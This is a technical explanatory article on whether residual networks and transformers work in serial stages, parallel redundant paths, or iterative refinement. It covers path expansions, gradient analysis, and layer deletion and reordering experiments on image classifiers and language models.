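# Serial stages and parallel redundant pathways in deep residual networks

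## What would it mean for a residual network to work in stages or in parallel?

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its own input and passes on the sum. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for classifying photographs, and transformers, the networks behind present-day language models, also use it. Because the sum includes the input, information can bypass any layer. The layers might work in stages, with later layers depending on the results of earlier ones. Or they might work in parallel, with each adding a partial, partly redundant contribution to a common total, largely regardless of what the others added. The same equation describes both accounts, so they are easy to confuse.

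### Adding instead of replacing

In a plain network each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it, and hands on only the result. With y₀ for the input and f₁, f₂, f₃ for three layers, the output is

y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀)))

and whatever f₁ throws away is gone for good. A residual block, which in what follows means the same as a layer, computes an update and adds it to what came in:

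yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

The motive was practical. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks got worse even on their own training data, although a deeper network could in principle copy a shallower one and let its extra layers do nothing. He and colleagues suspected that "do nothing" is a hard function for a stack of nonlinear layers to learn. A residual block does nothing simply by outputting zero. (Their first version also set negative numbers to zero after each addition. The equation above describes the simpler form, which leaves the sum alone.)

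Applying the rule n times gives

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁)

The output of two residual blocks is the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). The terms can be added in any order, but the last depends on the first block's output, f₁(y₀), which is part of the second block's input. If f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) is about equal to f₂(y₀), the two blocks work in parallel, even though one runs after the other. If the two values differ in a way that matters for the final output, the second block builds on the first. The architecture permits either, and training determines which occurs. The result may differ between pairs of blocks, or between inputs to the same pair. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) extend this expansion to the whole network, writing it as a collection of paths that each pass through some blocks and bypass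 the rest.

### The transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and each of its layers has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the last word of a prompt can draw on a name that came earlier. The feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer as two additions:

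a = Attention(Norm(h)),  ĥ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(ĥ)),  h′ = ĥ + m

Here h is the layer's input and h′ is its output. The MLP's input includes the output of attention, so even a single layer can perform two steps in sequence. Norm rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters a sublayer. This "pre-norm" arrangement was by far the more common one among leading models when Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) published *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It complicates the arithmetic a little, because removing one large update changes the scale of all the others in the input to every later layer.

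The running sum h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. In a large model the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so two layers can write in different directions and never interact. Information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so layer 30 can read what layer 3 wrote without involving the 26 layers in between. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

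A forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, produces one new token. A model that writes out its reasoning runs a new pass for each token and can use the text it has already written, so it can take many visible steps. The dispute over stages and parallel work is about what happens within a single pass. Csordás and colleagues point out that depth limits the number of successive steps in a pass, because each layer runs only once.

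### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct continuation is Austin. The question has since become a standard test case, and *ADAG* (2026), a method for automatically describing a model's internal mechanisms, was tested on a set of such capital questions.

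If the network works in serial stages, it first answers a sub-question. One layer combines "Dallas" and "state" and writes a representation of Texas into the residual stream. A later layer reads that representation, together with the cue that the prompt calls for a capital, and adds Austin. Without the representation of Texas, the later layer would lack the input it needs to do this.

In the parallel picture, the network can arrive at Austin without identifying Texas. The word "Dallas" raises the score of several names that often occur near it, and the word "capital" raises the score of capital cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first cue adds 3 points each to Houston and Austin, and the second adds 3 points each to Austin and Sacramento. Austin ends on 6 and the other two on 3. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give Austin about 91 percent. Partial cues can therefore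 together favor an answer that none of them determines alone. Redundancy here means that several blocks supply the same cue, so losing one has little effect.

Lindsey and colleagues also raise the possibility of a shortcut, in which the model has seen a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending. As in voting, Texas plays no role in this shortcut.

Serial and voting networks can give the same correct answers. If Oakland replaces Dallas in the prompt, a serial network finds California and then Sacramento, while a voting network reaches Sacramento through the cues "Oakland" and "capital". Telling them apart requires looking inside the network. Researchers can keep the Dallas prompt but replace the network's internal representation of Texas with the one for California. If the network works serially, the answer should change to Sacramento. If it works by voting, the answer should remain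 Austin, because no block uses the representation that changed. A network could also do both on the same prompt, in which case the answer might shift only partway toward Sacramento.

### Dependence, order and fixed position

Saying that a network "works in stages" can mean three things. Suppose computation A finds Texas and computation B finds Austin. The claim could be that B depends on A's result, that A must run before B, or that A sits at the same depth for every input. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, and experiments that support one may have no bearing on the others.

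Steps can have a required order without happening at fixed layers. Suppose the network links Dallas to Texas in layer 6 but links an obscure Texan town to Texas only in layer 14, and that several later layers can look up a state's capital. For each prompt, the lookup can happen only after the network has found the state. Yet no single layer is "the state-finding layer", and averaging over many prompts would blur the steps across layers.

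If computation B uses the result of computation A, A must come before B within a forward pass. But this need not fix the order of any two particular layers. Suppose layers 6 and 9 both write "Texas" to the residual stream, and layer 12 uses it to look up the capital. Moving layer 9 after layer 12 does no harm, because layer 12 still gets "Texas" from layer 6. So even if swapping layers does no damage, later layers may still depend on earlier ones.

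The order of two blocks can also matter when the later block doesn't use the earlier one's result. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the units that run in parallel inside an attention layer) and some MLP neurons clear out old information by reading what is in part of the stream and adding its negative. If one block clears a set of directions and the next writes Austin into them, the second block uses nothing that the first produced. But if the two run in reverse order, the clearing block erases Austin. So a drop in performance after two blocks are swapped does not prove that one uses the other's result.

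Position can also be fixed when neither of the other claims holds. Suppose layer 10 always adds the cue from the place name and layer 20 always adds the cue from the word "capital", each taking its information directly from the prompt. The two layers could be swapped without harming the prediction. Someone measuring where each kind of information appears would still find a consistent pattern over depth that looks much like a pair of stages. The proposal that language models pass through four recognisable stages is primarily a claim about position, in which a stage is a range of layers that does one kind of work on most inputs. Whether later stages need the results of earlier ones is a separate question.

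### Iterative refinement

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes a third view, which doesn't fit neatly into either the serial or the parallel account. In this view, a group of successive blocks all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate, and the later blocks improve it without producing a new kind of result.

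They make this precise by requiring every estimate in the group to be right on average. If aₖ is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it is approaching, then the average of aₖ − A over all inputs must be zero for every k. Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next shows that the average update must also be zero, so a block in such a group moves the feature up for some inputs and down for others. New features arise only between groups, which in image networks means the points where the vectors change size. A standard transformer's residual stream keeps one width throughout, so the account gives less help there in locating the boundaries between groups.

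Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement through the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. If a block's update F(h) is small, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The gradient ∂L/∂h gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so a block lowers the error when its update points against the gradient. Such a block resembles one small step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, but applied to the activations instead of the weights. The approximation fails for large updates, and a block that makes one may well be doing something other than refinement. Jastrzębski and colleagues allow that refinement and the ensemble view, their name for the parallel picture, may each explain part of the success of residual networks.

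Belrose and colleagues apply the idea to language models and treat each layer as a small revision of a provisional prediction of the next token. On the Dallas prompt, the prediction might begin as a spread over American place names, narrow to cities in Texas, and settle on Austin. Unlike a vote, a correction depends on the current estimate, so the blocks aren't fully independent, but it matters little which block contributed what to that estimate. The boundary with the serial picture isn't sharp, because a rough early estimate that amounts to "somewhere in Texas" is close to the answer to a sub-question.

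### Looking inside

Most of the evidence comes from a few tools. One is layer deletion, also called zero ablation or skipping, which removes a block's update at test time but keeps the bypass, so that yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁. In a transformer, this removes both the attention and MLP updates.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information, such as the name of a state, from a layer's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a successful probe shows a correlation but doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Finding Texas with a probe in layer 15 is consistent with every picture above, including the one where Texas is present in the stream but no later layer uses it.

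The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate residual stream, as if all remaining updates were zero, to get a provisional prediction at that depth. It is unreliable for some models, which Belrose and colleagues attribute partly to the same feature having different representations at different depths. Their tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer to correct for this.

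KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a final prediction p and a provisional prediction q, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, and it equals zero when the two agree. If p gives Austin 90 percent and Houston 10 percent while q gives each 50, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Researchers often plot this number against depth. Refinement and votes arriving one after another would both produce a smooth fall towards zero, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

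### What each picture predicts

In the extreme serial case, every layer computes an entirely new representation. Greff and colleagues argue that deleting a layer should then give the next one input unlike any in its training, and accuracy should fall almost to chance. If only a few layers answer sub-questions, the damage should be more selective. The network might fail to name the capital of Texas but still write grammatically. For ensembles, Veit and colleagues expect performance to decline smoothly as members are removed. Csordás and colleagues infer from the serial view that a problem with more steps should use more layers, with later steps in later layers. The refinement view suggests only that the estimate takes longer to settle on a harder question. The table gives the pure forms, and a real network may mix them.

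| Picture | Deleting a layer | Reordering layers | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Severe damage where an input needs the missing result, unless another layer also supplies it | Severe damage when a layer runs before the one whose result it uses | More layers in use, with later steps at greater depth |
| Parallel | Slight damage, growing smoothly as more layers go | Slight damage | More cues to add up, but no need for more depth |
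| Iterative refinement | Slight damage, worse for the early, rough estimates | Slight damage within a group of blocks, worse for long moves | A prediction that settles later, with no new intermediate answers |

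## Can a residual network be written out as a collection of short paths?

The best-known form of the parallel picture is the list of paths that Veit and colleagues call the unraveled view. Summing over these paths gives the gradients exactly, but for the values that an ordinary network computes, the sum omits part of the effect that one block has on another.

### Eight routes through three blocks

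Take a network with three residual blocks and substitute the definition of each block's input, one block at a time:

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

= [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

= [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ occurs eight times in the last line, and each occurrence starts one path. Each path can be labelled with a string of ones and zeros, so 101 is the path that enters f₁, bypasses f₂ and enters f₃. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. A plain network of three blocks has only the path 111.

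The length of a path is the number of blocks it enters. Of the eight paths here, one has length 0, three have length 1, three have length 2 and one has length 3. In general, C(n,k) paths have length k, where C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with mean n/2, like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin.

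Researchers on image networks count every set of weights as a layer, so the "110-layer" network that Veit and colleagues studied has 54 residual blocks of two layers each, plus one layer at either end. It has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. On average they cross 27 blocks, half the total, and more than 95 percent of them cross between 19 and 35. Because a typical path is this long, the case for short paths has to depend on how much each path contributes, rather than on path counts alone.

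### A contribution that belongs to no path

In the last line of the expansion, f₃ acts on the sum of four terms, so the line is not a sum over eight paths, although it looks like one. Splitting it into eight terms would require replacing f₃(a + b) with f₃(a) + f₃(b), which is correct only if f₃ is linear.

A two-block example shows the problem. Let y₀ = 1, f₁(x) = 0.6x and f₂(x) = max(0, x − 1.5), so f₂ outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1.5. The first block brings the running sum to 1.6, and the second adds f₂(1.6) = 0.1, for an output of 1.7. If f₂ is instead applied separately to the two paths that reach it, its inputs are 1 and 0.6. It outputs zero for both, so the four paths add up to only 1.6. The missing 0.1 can't be assigned to any single path, because it arises only when the original input and the first block's update are added together before f₂ is applied. The example also shows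 serial dependence, since the second block would add nothing without f₁.

For an ordinary network, the sum that does hold exactly is the earlier one, with n + 1 terms. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, draw this line clearly. The split into 2ⁿ terms is exact only for gradients and for linear networks. If each block multiplies its input by a matrix, fᵢ(y) = Aᵢy, then two blocks give

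y₂ = (I + A₂)(I + A₁)y₀ = y₀ + A₁y₀ + A₂y₀ + A₂A₁y₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each of the four paths has its own term, and nothing is left over.

For nonlinear networks, Chen and colleagues approximate each block around each incoming path with Taylor polynomials, which estimate a function near a point from its value and derivatives there. This gives 2ⁿ path terms plus a remainder, which need not vanish as the polynomials gain more terms. The toy network is an extreme case (their theory assumes smooth functions, and f₂ has a corner). f₂ is flat around both 1 and 0.6, so all its derivatives there are zero, and no Taylor polynomial built at those points can capture its rise after 1.5. The remainder stays at 0.1 however many terms one adds. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the expansion as a way to rewrite a network, not as an approximation to it. In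 experiments on language models, however, they found that the remainder can be small, with the path terms giving nearly the same pattern of token scores as the full model.

### Attention with the patterns held fixed

Attention in a transformer comes close to the linear case. An attention head first calculates an attention pattern, a table of weights for how much each position reads from each earlier one. It then uses those weights and fixed matrices to move information between positions. Only the pattern involves a nonlinear function, softmax. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running a model twice, recording the patterns on the first run and forcing the same ones on the second. If the model has no MLPs and normalisation is ignored, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, and the sum over paths is exact.

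In a one-layer model of this kind, the sum has a direct path from the current token to the output, plus one path through each head. The direct path can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A two-layer model with H heads per layer has 1 + 2H + H² paths, of which H² pass through a head in both layers.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already derived the same structure for any depth, with C(L,k)·Hᵏ paths of length k in a network of L layers. They also had a reason to expect long paths to matter little. In a stack of attention layers with no bypass and no MLPs, the vectors at all positions converge towards a single shared vector extremely fast as depth grows, so a long path through attention alone loses most of the information about which token stood where. They infer that attention networks with bypasses rely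 heavily on short paths and behave like ensembles of shallow networks, though they add that the members are interdependent, since each head lies on many paths. The inference is weaker for a complete transformer, because MLPs slow this convergence.

Elhage and colleagues tested how much paths of different lengths matter in a small two-layer model. They recorded the model's attention patterns, then reran it with those patterns fixed and every head's output removed from the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the next run, they put back the outputs the heads had produced in the previous run, which also allowed paths through one head. A further run allowed paths through two. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures what each length adds. Paths through two heads added little, and most of the improvement beyond the direct path came from single heads in the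 second layer.

The same model contains one of the best-understood serial mechanisms in any transformer, even though that result makes it sound like a vote among shallow paths. Some of its second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head raises the score of "Curie". To find the right place, the induction head needs a first-layer head to have marked each position with the token before it. It uses these marks to calculate its attention pattern, which the frozen expansion takes as given. The copying step therefore counts as a path of length one, although it depends on a result from the first layer. Elhage and colleagues stress that their length test does not measure this kind of dependence.

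The exact expansion also doesn't cover the MLPs, because their activation function can't be frozen into a fixed matrix in the same way. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### How much gradient each path carries

Gradients are different because a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, for which every smooth function is linear. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of fᵢ at the input block i received. The derivative of the network's output with respect to its input is then the product (I + Jₙ)…(I + J₁), which multiplies out into exactly 2ⁿ terms. In the two-block example, the derivative of f₁ is 0.6, and the derivative of f₂ at 1.6 is 1.

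| Path | Value when each path runs separately | Gradient in the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| f₁, then f₂ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the paths | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Whole network | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Veit and colleagues used this decomposition to find out which paths a network learns through. They ran a batch of images forward through all of a trained 54-block network, then picked k blocks at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient only through the residual function at those k blocks, and only through the bypass at the other 54 − k. The gradient that reached the input had therefore followed a single path of length k, and they recorded its norm, or overall size. They took 1,000 measurements for each length, using random batches from the training images.

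The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with path length. Veit and colleagues then multiplied the typical norm at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which is 10 to 34 of the network's 110 layers. Those paths make up only 0.45 percent of all paths. Deep plain networks had long had the problem of vanishing gradients, in which the training signal shrinks at every layer on its way back until the early layers receive almost none. Veit and colleagues conclude that residual networks don't solve this problem, because their long paths still carry almost no gradient and training happens through the short ones.

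A linear toy shows how such a small minority can dominate. Suppose that each block scales a signal by w, while the bypass leaves it alone. A path of length k then carries wᵏ, and all the paths of that length together carry C(n,k)wᵏ. Summed over every k this gives (1 + w)ⁿ, and the mean length, weighted by what the paths carry, is

nw/(1 + w)

For n = 54 and w = 0.2, the mean length is 9 instead of 27. Paths of length 27 outnumber those of length 9 by more than 300,000 to one, but each contributes so little that together they supply about one part in 70 million of the total. About 96 percent of the total comes from paths of length 5 to 17. The value 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows that modest updates are enough to produce the pattern. If w were 1, the mean length would again be 27.

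The calculation from the real network has two weak points. It adds up the sizes of the gradients as if they all pointed the same way, although gradients along different paths can partly cancel. Its conclusion about training also rests on a network that had already finished training. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, helps with both. She grouped the paths by length and measured the size of each group's sum, which accounts for cancellation. Short paths also dominated in her networks, which were untrained stacks of 48 transformer-type feed-forward blocks. How strongly they dominated depended on one ratio, the scale of a block's contribution relative to the bypass, which plays the same role as w in the toy. Her networks had no attention, and the ones that Veit and colleagues measured were image classifiers, so neither result comes from a trained language model.

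Everett's analysis also suggests why path lengths may vary with depth inside one network. In a pre-norm network, the residual stream grows as updates accumulate, but the input to each block keeps a standard size. A given change to the stream therefore affects a late block less than an early one, so the ratio falls and the deep layers move closer to the ensemble regime. She describes a trade-off between sending the gradient through the blocks and sending it around them. Each pass through a block reduces the number of independent directions in which the gradient can vary, and the bypass restores them. But if the entire gradient went around the blocks, the network would act as a collection of single layers that never build on one another. Many leading models don't scale down their updates, which Everett takes as a hint that the stronger contribution from the blocks is useful.

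Veit and colleagues checked their conclusion by training a new network on short paths alone. For each batch of images, they picked 23 of the 54 blocks and trained only those. Paths through 23 blocks have a mean length of 11.5, near the middle of the range from 5 to 17. The new network had an error rate of 5.96 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 6.10 percent for the network trained normally. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

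### Is "ensemble" the right word?

In machine learning, an ensemble usually means several separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. The paths of a residual network are much less separate. The 110-layer network has about 1.7 million parameters and roughly ten billion paths for each one. Every block lies on half of the paths, so training can't adjust one path without changing an enormous number of others. Training also doesn't require any path to classify an image on its own, because it evaluates only the combined output.

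Veit and colleagues concede that residual networks "are not strict ensembles" and claim only that the networks behave like ensembles as they lose blocks. Calling them ensembles is defensible in this weaker sense, but it leaves open what the paths contribute and how much they depend on each other.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, set out to put the idea on a firmer footing. They too call the analogy inexact, because the paths share parameters. They multiply each block's update by a number λ and expand the network's output in powers of λ, starting from the vector z that enters the first block:

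z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

The last sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. In the λ term, every block acts on the original z as though no other block existed, so the blocks act purely in parallel. The λ² term measures serial dependence between pairs of blocks. It uses the derivative F′ⱼ(z) to estimate how much block j's output changes because block i has already added its output to the stream, which differs from simply applying block j to block i's output, Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)).

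Dherin and Munn call all of these terms a hierarchy of ensembles and present the formula as confirmation of the ensemble view. That seems generous, since a term that exists only because one block changes another's input doesn't fit naturally in an ensemble. The formula could equally well be read as separating parallel work from serial work. It is also a Taylor expansion, so its first few terms describe a network well only when the updates are small. Ordinary networks have λ = 1. At that value, all the terms after the first order are zero in the two-block example, and the series gives 1.6, missing the same 0.1 as before.

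Dherin and Munn's experiments offer some evidence that the higher-order terms matter. The number of terms of order k grows roughly as nᵏ/k!, so without normalisation a deep network's output can explode. Setting λ = 1/n prevents this but makes the higher-order terms fade quickly, while λ = 1/√n leaves them stronger. With 100 blocks and no normalisation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.53 percent with 1/n and 89.02 percent with 1/√n, which matched a network with normalisation. With 1,000 blocks the gap was wider, at 81.52 and 86.82 percent. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because a larger λ also strengthens the first-order term.

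Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) ran a more direct test in *Multi-Residual Networks*. If depth mainly supplies more paths, a shallow network with several functions side by side in each block should do about as well as a deep one. They built a 14-layer network with ten functions in each of its six blocks, which has about as many parameters as the 110-layer network. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42 percent, compared with published results of 6.61 and 6.37 percent for two versions of the 110-layer network.

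This is a striking match, but the same work also shows its limits. Abdi and Nahavandi's own 110-layer network had an error of 6.02 percent, clearly better than the 14-layer network. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block, again with the same number of parameters, had an error of 7.37 percent. In a smaller pair, a network with 8 layers and four functions per block had an error of 9.28 percent, against 7.75 percent for an ordinary 24-layer network. Width replaced further depth without loss only from about 20 layers upwards. A 20-layer network matched a 68-layer one, and a 30-layer network slightly outperformed the 110-layer one. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where an 18-layer network did worse than a 34-layer one and a 101-layer network did narrowly better than a 200-layer one.

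The experiment is also evidence against the number of paths as an explanation for accuracy. Abdi and Nahavandi credit the 14-layer network with 2⁶⁰ paths, assuming that a path can enter or bypass each of its 60 functions. But functions in the same block run side by side, so a path can enter at most one of them, and the true number of paths is 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. The 110-layer network has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths, ten billion times as many, yet the two networks' accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other, so the number of paths can't matter much. The two networks do have similar numbers of functions and parameters.

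Even a perfect match would show only that a shallow, wide network can solve the same task. The deep network might still solve it in another way.

### Short gradient paths and deep functions

Short gradient paths don't imply that the network computes shallow functions, as the two-block example shows. The path that enters only f₂ carries a gradient of 1. Removing f₁ lowers the input to f₂ from 1.6 to 1, where f₂ is flat and the gradient along the same path is zero. The path bypasses f₁, but its gradient is nonzero only because of f₁'s output. The measurements on the 54-block network have the same dependence. Veit and colleagues ran each batch forward through every block before they selected a path for the backward pass, so all the derivatives along a five-block path depend on what the full network computed, and their product isn't the gradient of a separate five-block network.

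The training run on short paths didn't remove serial computation either. Each batch passed through 23 blocks in order, and the last block could use the results of the other 22. The run shows that a network can learn to classify CIFAR-10 photographs without ever training more than 23 blocks in a row, but those 23 may still have depended on one another.

These paths are also short only relative to a very deep network. In the linear toy with w = 0.2, the signal grows by a factor of about 18,900 over 54 blocks, and the bypass and all the single-block paths together contribute only 11.8. Nearly all of the growth factor comes from paths that cross several blocks. The Dallas question needs just two dependent steps, so a path of 5 to 17 blocks is more than long enough for both.

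## What happens when layers are deleted, reordered or run side by side?

Damaging a trained network and measuring what it loses is a more direct test than tracing paths. Researchers have deleted blocks, swapped neighbouring ones, shuffled long stretches and run a dozen layers in parallel on the same input. They mostly did so without retraining, so the remaining blocks had no chance to adapt. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2024 and used networks that are now old or small, so they are not direct evidence about current models, but they still provide much of the support for the parallel picture.

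### Image classifiers in 2016

Veit and colleagues compared their 54-block residual network with VGG, a plain network without bypasses, on CIFAR-10, which has ten image categories. Their 15-layer VGG had layers of equal width so that the layers on either side of a deleted one would still fit together. Deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance, about 10 percent. Deleting one block of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting a downsampling block, where the image representation changes size, did modest damage. A 66-block residual network for ImageNet gave similar results. Neither residual network had been specially trained to tolerate deletions, for example with stochastic depth, which drops random layers during training.

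When a layer is deleted from either network, the next layer receives the deleted layer's input. In VGG, this input may differ greatly from what the next layer was trained to process, because every layer re-encodes its input. In the residual network, it differs only by the update that the deleted block would have added. Part of the difference in how the two networks respond to deletion therefore comes from how much the bypass preserves, regardless of what the blocks do with it.

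Deleting more blocks at random raised the error smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, it was around 20 percent, roughly three times that of the intact network. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, which is 2⁻¹⁰ or about one in a thousand. Veit and colleagues mistakenly give the remaining share as roughly 10⁻⁶, which makes the network look more robust than it was.

The share of surviving paths is a poor guide to the damage, since deleting one block removes half of them. In the linear toy model, where each block adds 0.2 times its input to the signal, each deletion divides the total signal by 1.2. Ten deletions therefore leave 0.1 percent of the paths but 16 percent of the signal.

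The smooth rise in error, which Veit and colleagues take as evidence of ensemble-like behavior, can also come from averaging all-or-nothing failures. Suppose the 54 blocks formed 27 pairs, each partner could fully replace the other, and the network failed only when it lost both blocks in a pair. No single deletion would do any harm. The chance of losing at least one whole pair would be 2 percent after two random deletions, 18 percent after five and 64 percent after ten. The average error would therefore climb steadily, even though each damaged network either worked perfectly or didn't work at all.

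Veit and colleagues also reordered the network by swapping random pairs of blocks that handle representations of the same size, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of blocks still in their original order minus the number now reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal, and it averages 0 over random orders. The error again rose smoothly as tau fell. If each block in a same-size group strictly needed the one before it, the network would have failed after a few swaps. The result applies only to the order of blocks within these groups, because the order of the groups did not change.

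### Single deletions and swaps in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test in 2023 on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

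They believed that nobody had tried this on a transformer before, but Bhojanapalli, Veit and colleagues had published a study of transformers for image classification in 2021. According to *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024), that study also found a substantial drop when the first few layers were missing.

Average error on ordinary text can hide the effect of deleting a layer that matters for only a few predictions. Suppose the deletion raised the error on one prediction in a thousand by 5 natural-log units and didn't affect the rest. The average error would rise by 0.005 and perplexity by half a percent. Deleting a layer that finds which state an American city is in could therefore barely change the average.

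In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of 16 models from five open families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the main tests, they ran four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text, deleting each layer in turn or swapping it with the next layer. They measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions and the share of positions where the most probable token stayed the same. They also ran three standard benchmarks on all 16 models and found a similar trend.

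After a layer was deleted or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-choice accuracy. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Without the first layer in its place, predictions spread over many tokens instead of collapsing onto one, as if the input had been lost. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer completes the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and they base a wider theory of stages on such differences between layers. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

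Whether 95 percent is high depends on the task. If each token independently kept its top choice 95 percent of the time, a 20-token answer would keep all of them about 36 percent of the time. At 72 percent, it would do so about once in 700 attempts. Many changed tokens will be harmless synonyms, but one wrong digit spoils a calculation.

The measurements also depend on what replaces the missing update. Lad and colleagues replace it with zero. The usual alternative, mean ablation, uses the layer's average update over many inputs. Belrose and colleagues warn that zeroing part of a network's activations can give later layers input unlike anything in training, so the damage overstates how much information was lost. For example, if a layer always adds the same constant, later layers may rely on it even though it carries no information about the prompt.

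### What a harmless swap can prove

Lad and colleagues matched their swaps with deletions, so a swap that gave the order 1-2-4-3-5 corresponded to a deletion that gave 1-2-4-5. Layer 4 runs without layer 3's update in both versions, so any difference comes from what layer 3 contributes when it runs late. In the middle of the network, the swaps did less harm than the deletions, so a layer can still do something useful when it runs one place late. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found the same in image transformers. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations in a forward pass commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but they add that the question needs more experiments.

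Commuting is a weaker property than independence. For blocks f and g with input x, the two orders give

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))  and  x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

Swapping two residual blocks leaves the result unchanged if neither block affects the other's output, as in the parallel picture, or if the two effects happen to be equal. For example, if the blocks compute the updates f(x) = 0.5x and g(x) = 0.2x, either order gives 1.8x. If both blocks instead receive the original x and the network adds their updates to it, the result is only 1.7x. The missing 0.1x is the part of the second block's output that depends on the first. Swapping the blocks cannot reveal this dependence, so running them side by side is the stricter test.

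Lad and colleagues also measured how moving a layer changes its update in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The updates from displaced components mostly kept about the same direction. If a layer's update hardly changes when the layer swaps places with its neighbour, the update can't depend much on that neighbour.

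The effect of swapping neighbouring layers differs with depth. In part of the first half of the network, when an MLP ran one place early, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. Lad and colleagues see this as a sign of iterative refinement, since a block that corrects an estimate will make whichever correction is due next. In the second half, the MLPs' outputs kept their usual direction after a swap, and the outputs of neighbouring MLPs were nearly at right angles to each other. That fits specialised layers working in parallel. Attention heads in the second half became more sensitive to layer order in Pythia but more interchangeable in GPT-2.

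### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

Moving one layer by one place is a mild disturbance. Sun and colleagues rearranged many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and in BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model, which they tested on language-understanding tasks. They kept an equal number of layers intact at each end, altered everything in between, and widened the altered stretch step by step. They didn't retrain Llama, but the standard evaluation of BERT includes some fine-tuning, which gave that model a chance to adapt. For Llama, they rescaled the scores on five benchmarks so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's score, and reported the median.

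The title comes from an analogy in which painters pass a canvas down a line. Each painter adds a few strokes or passes it on unchanged, and a painter who works out of turn can still add something recognisable.

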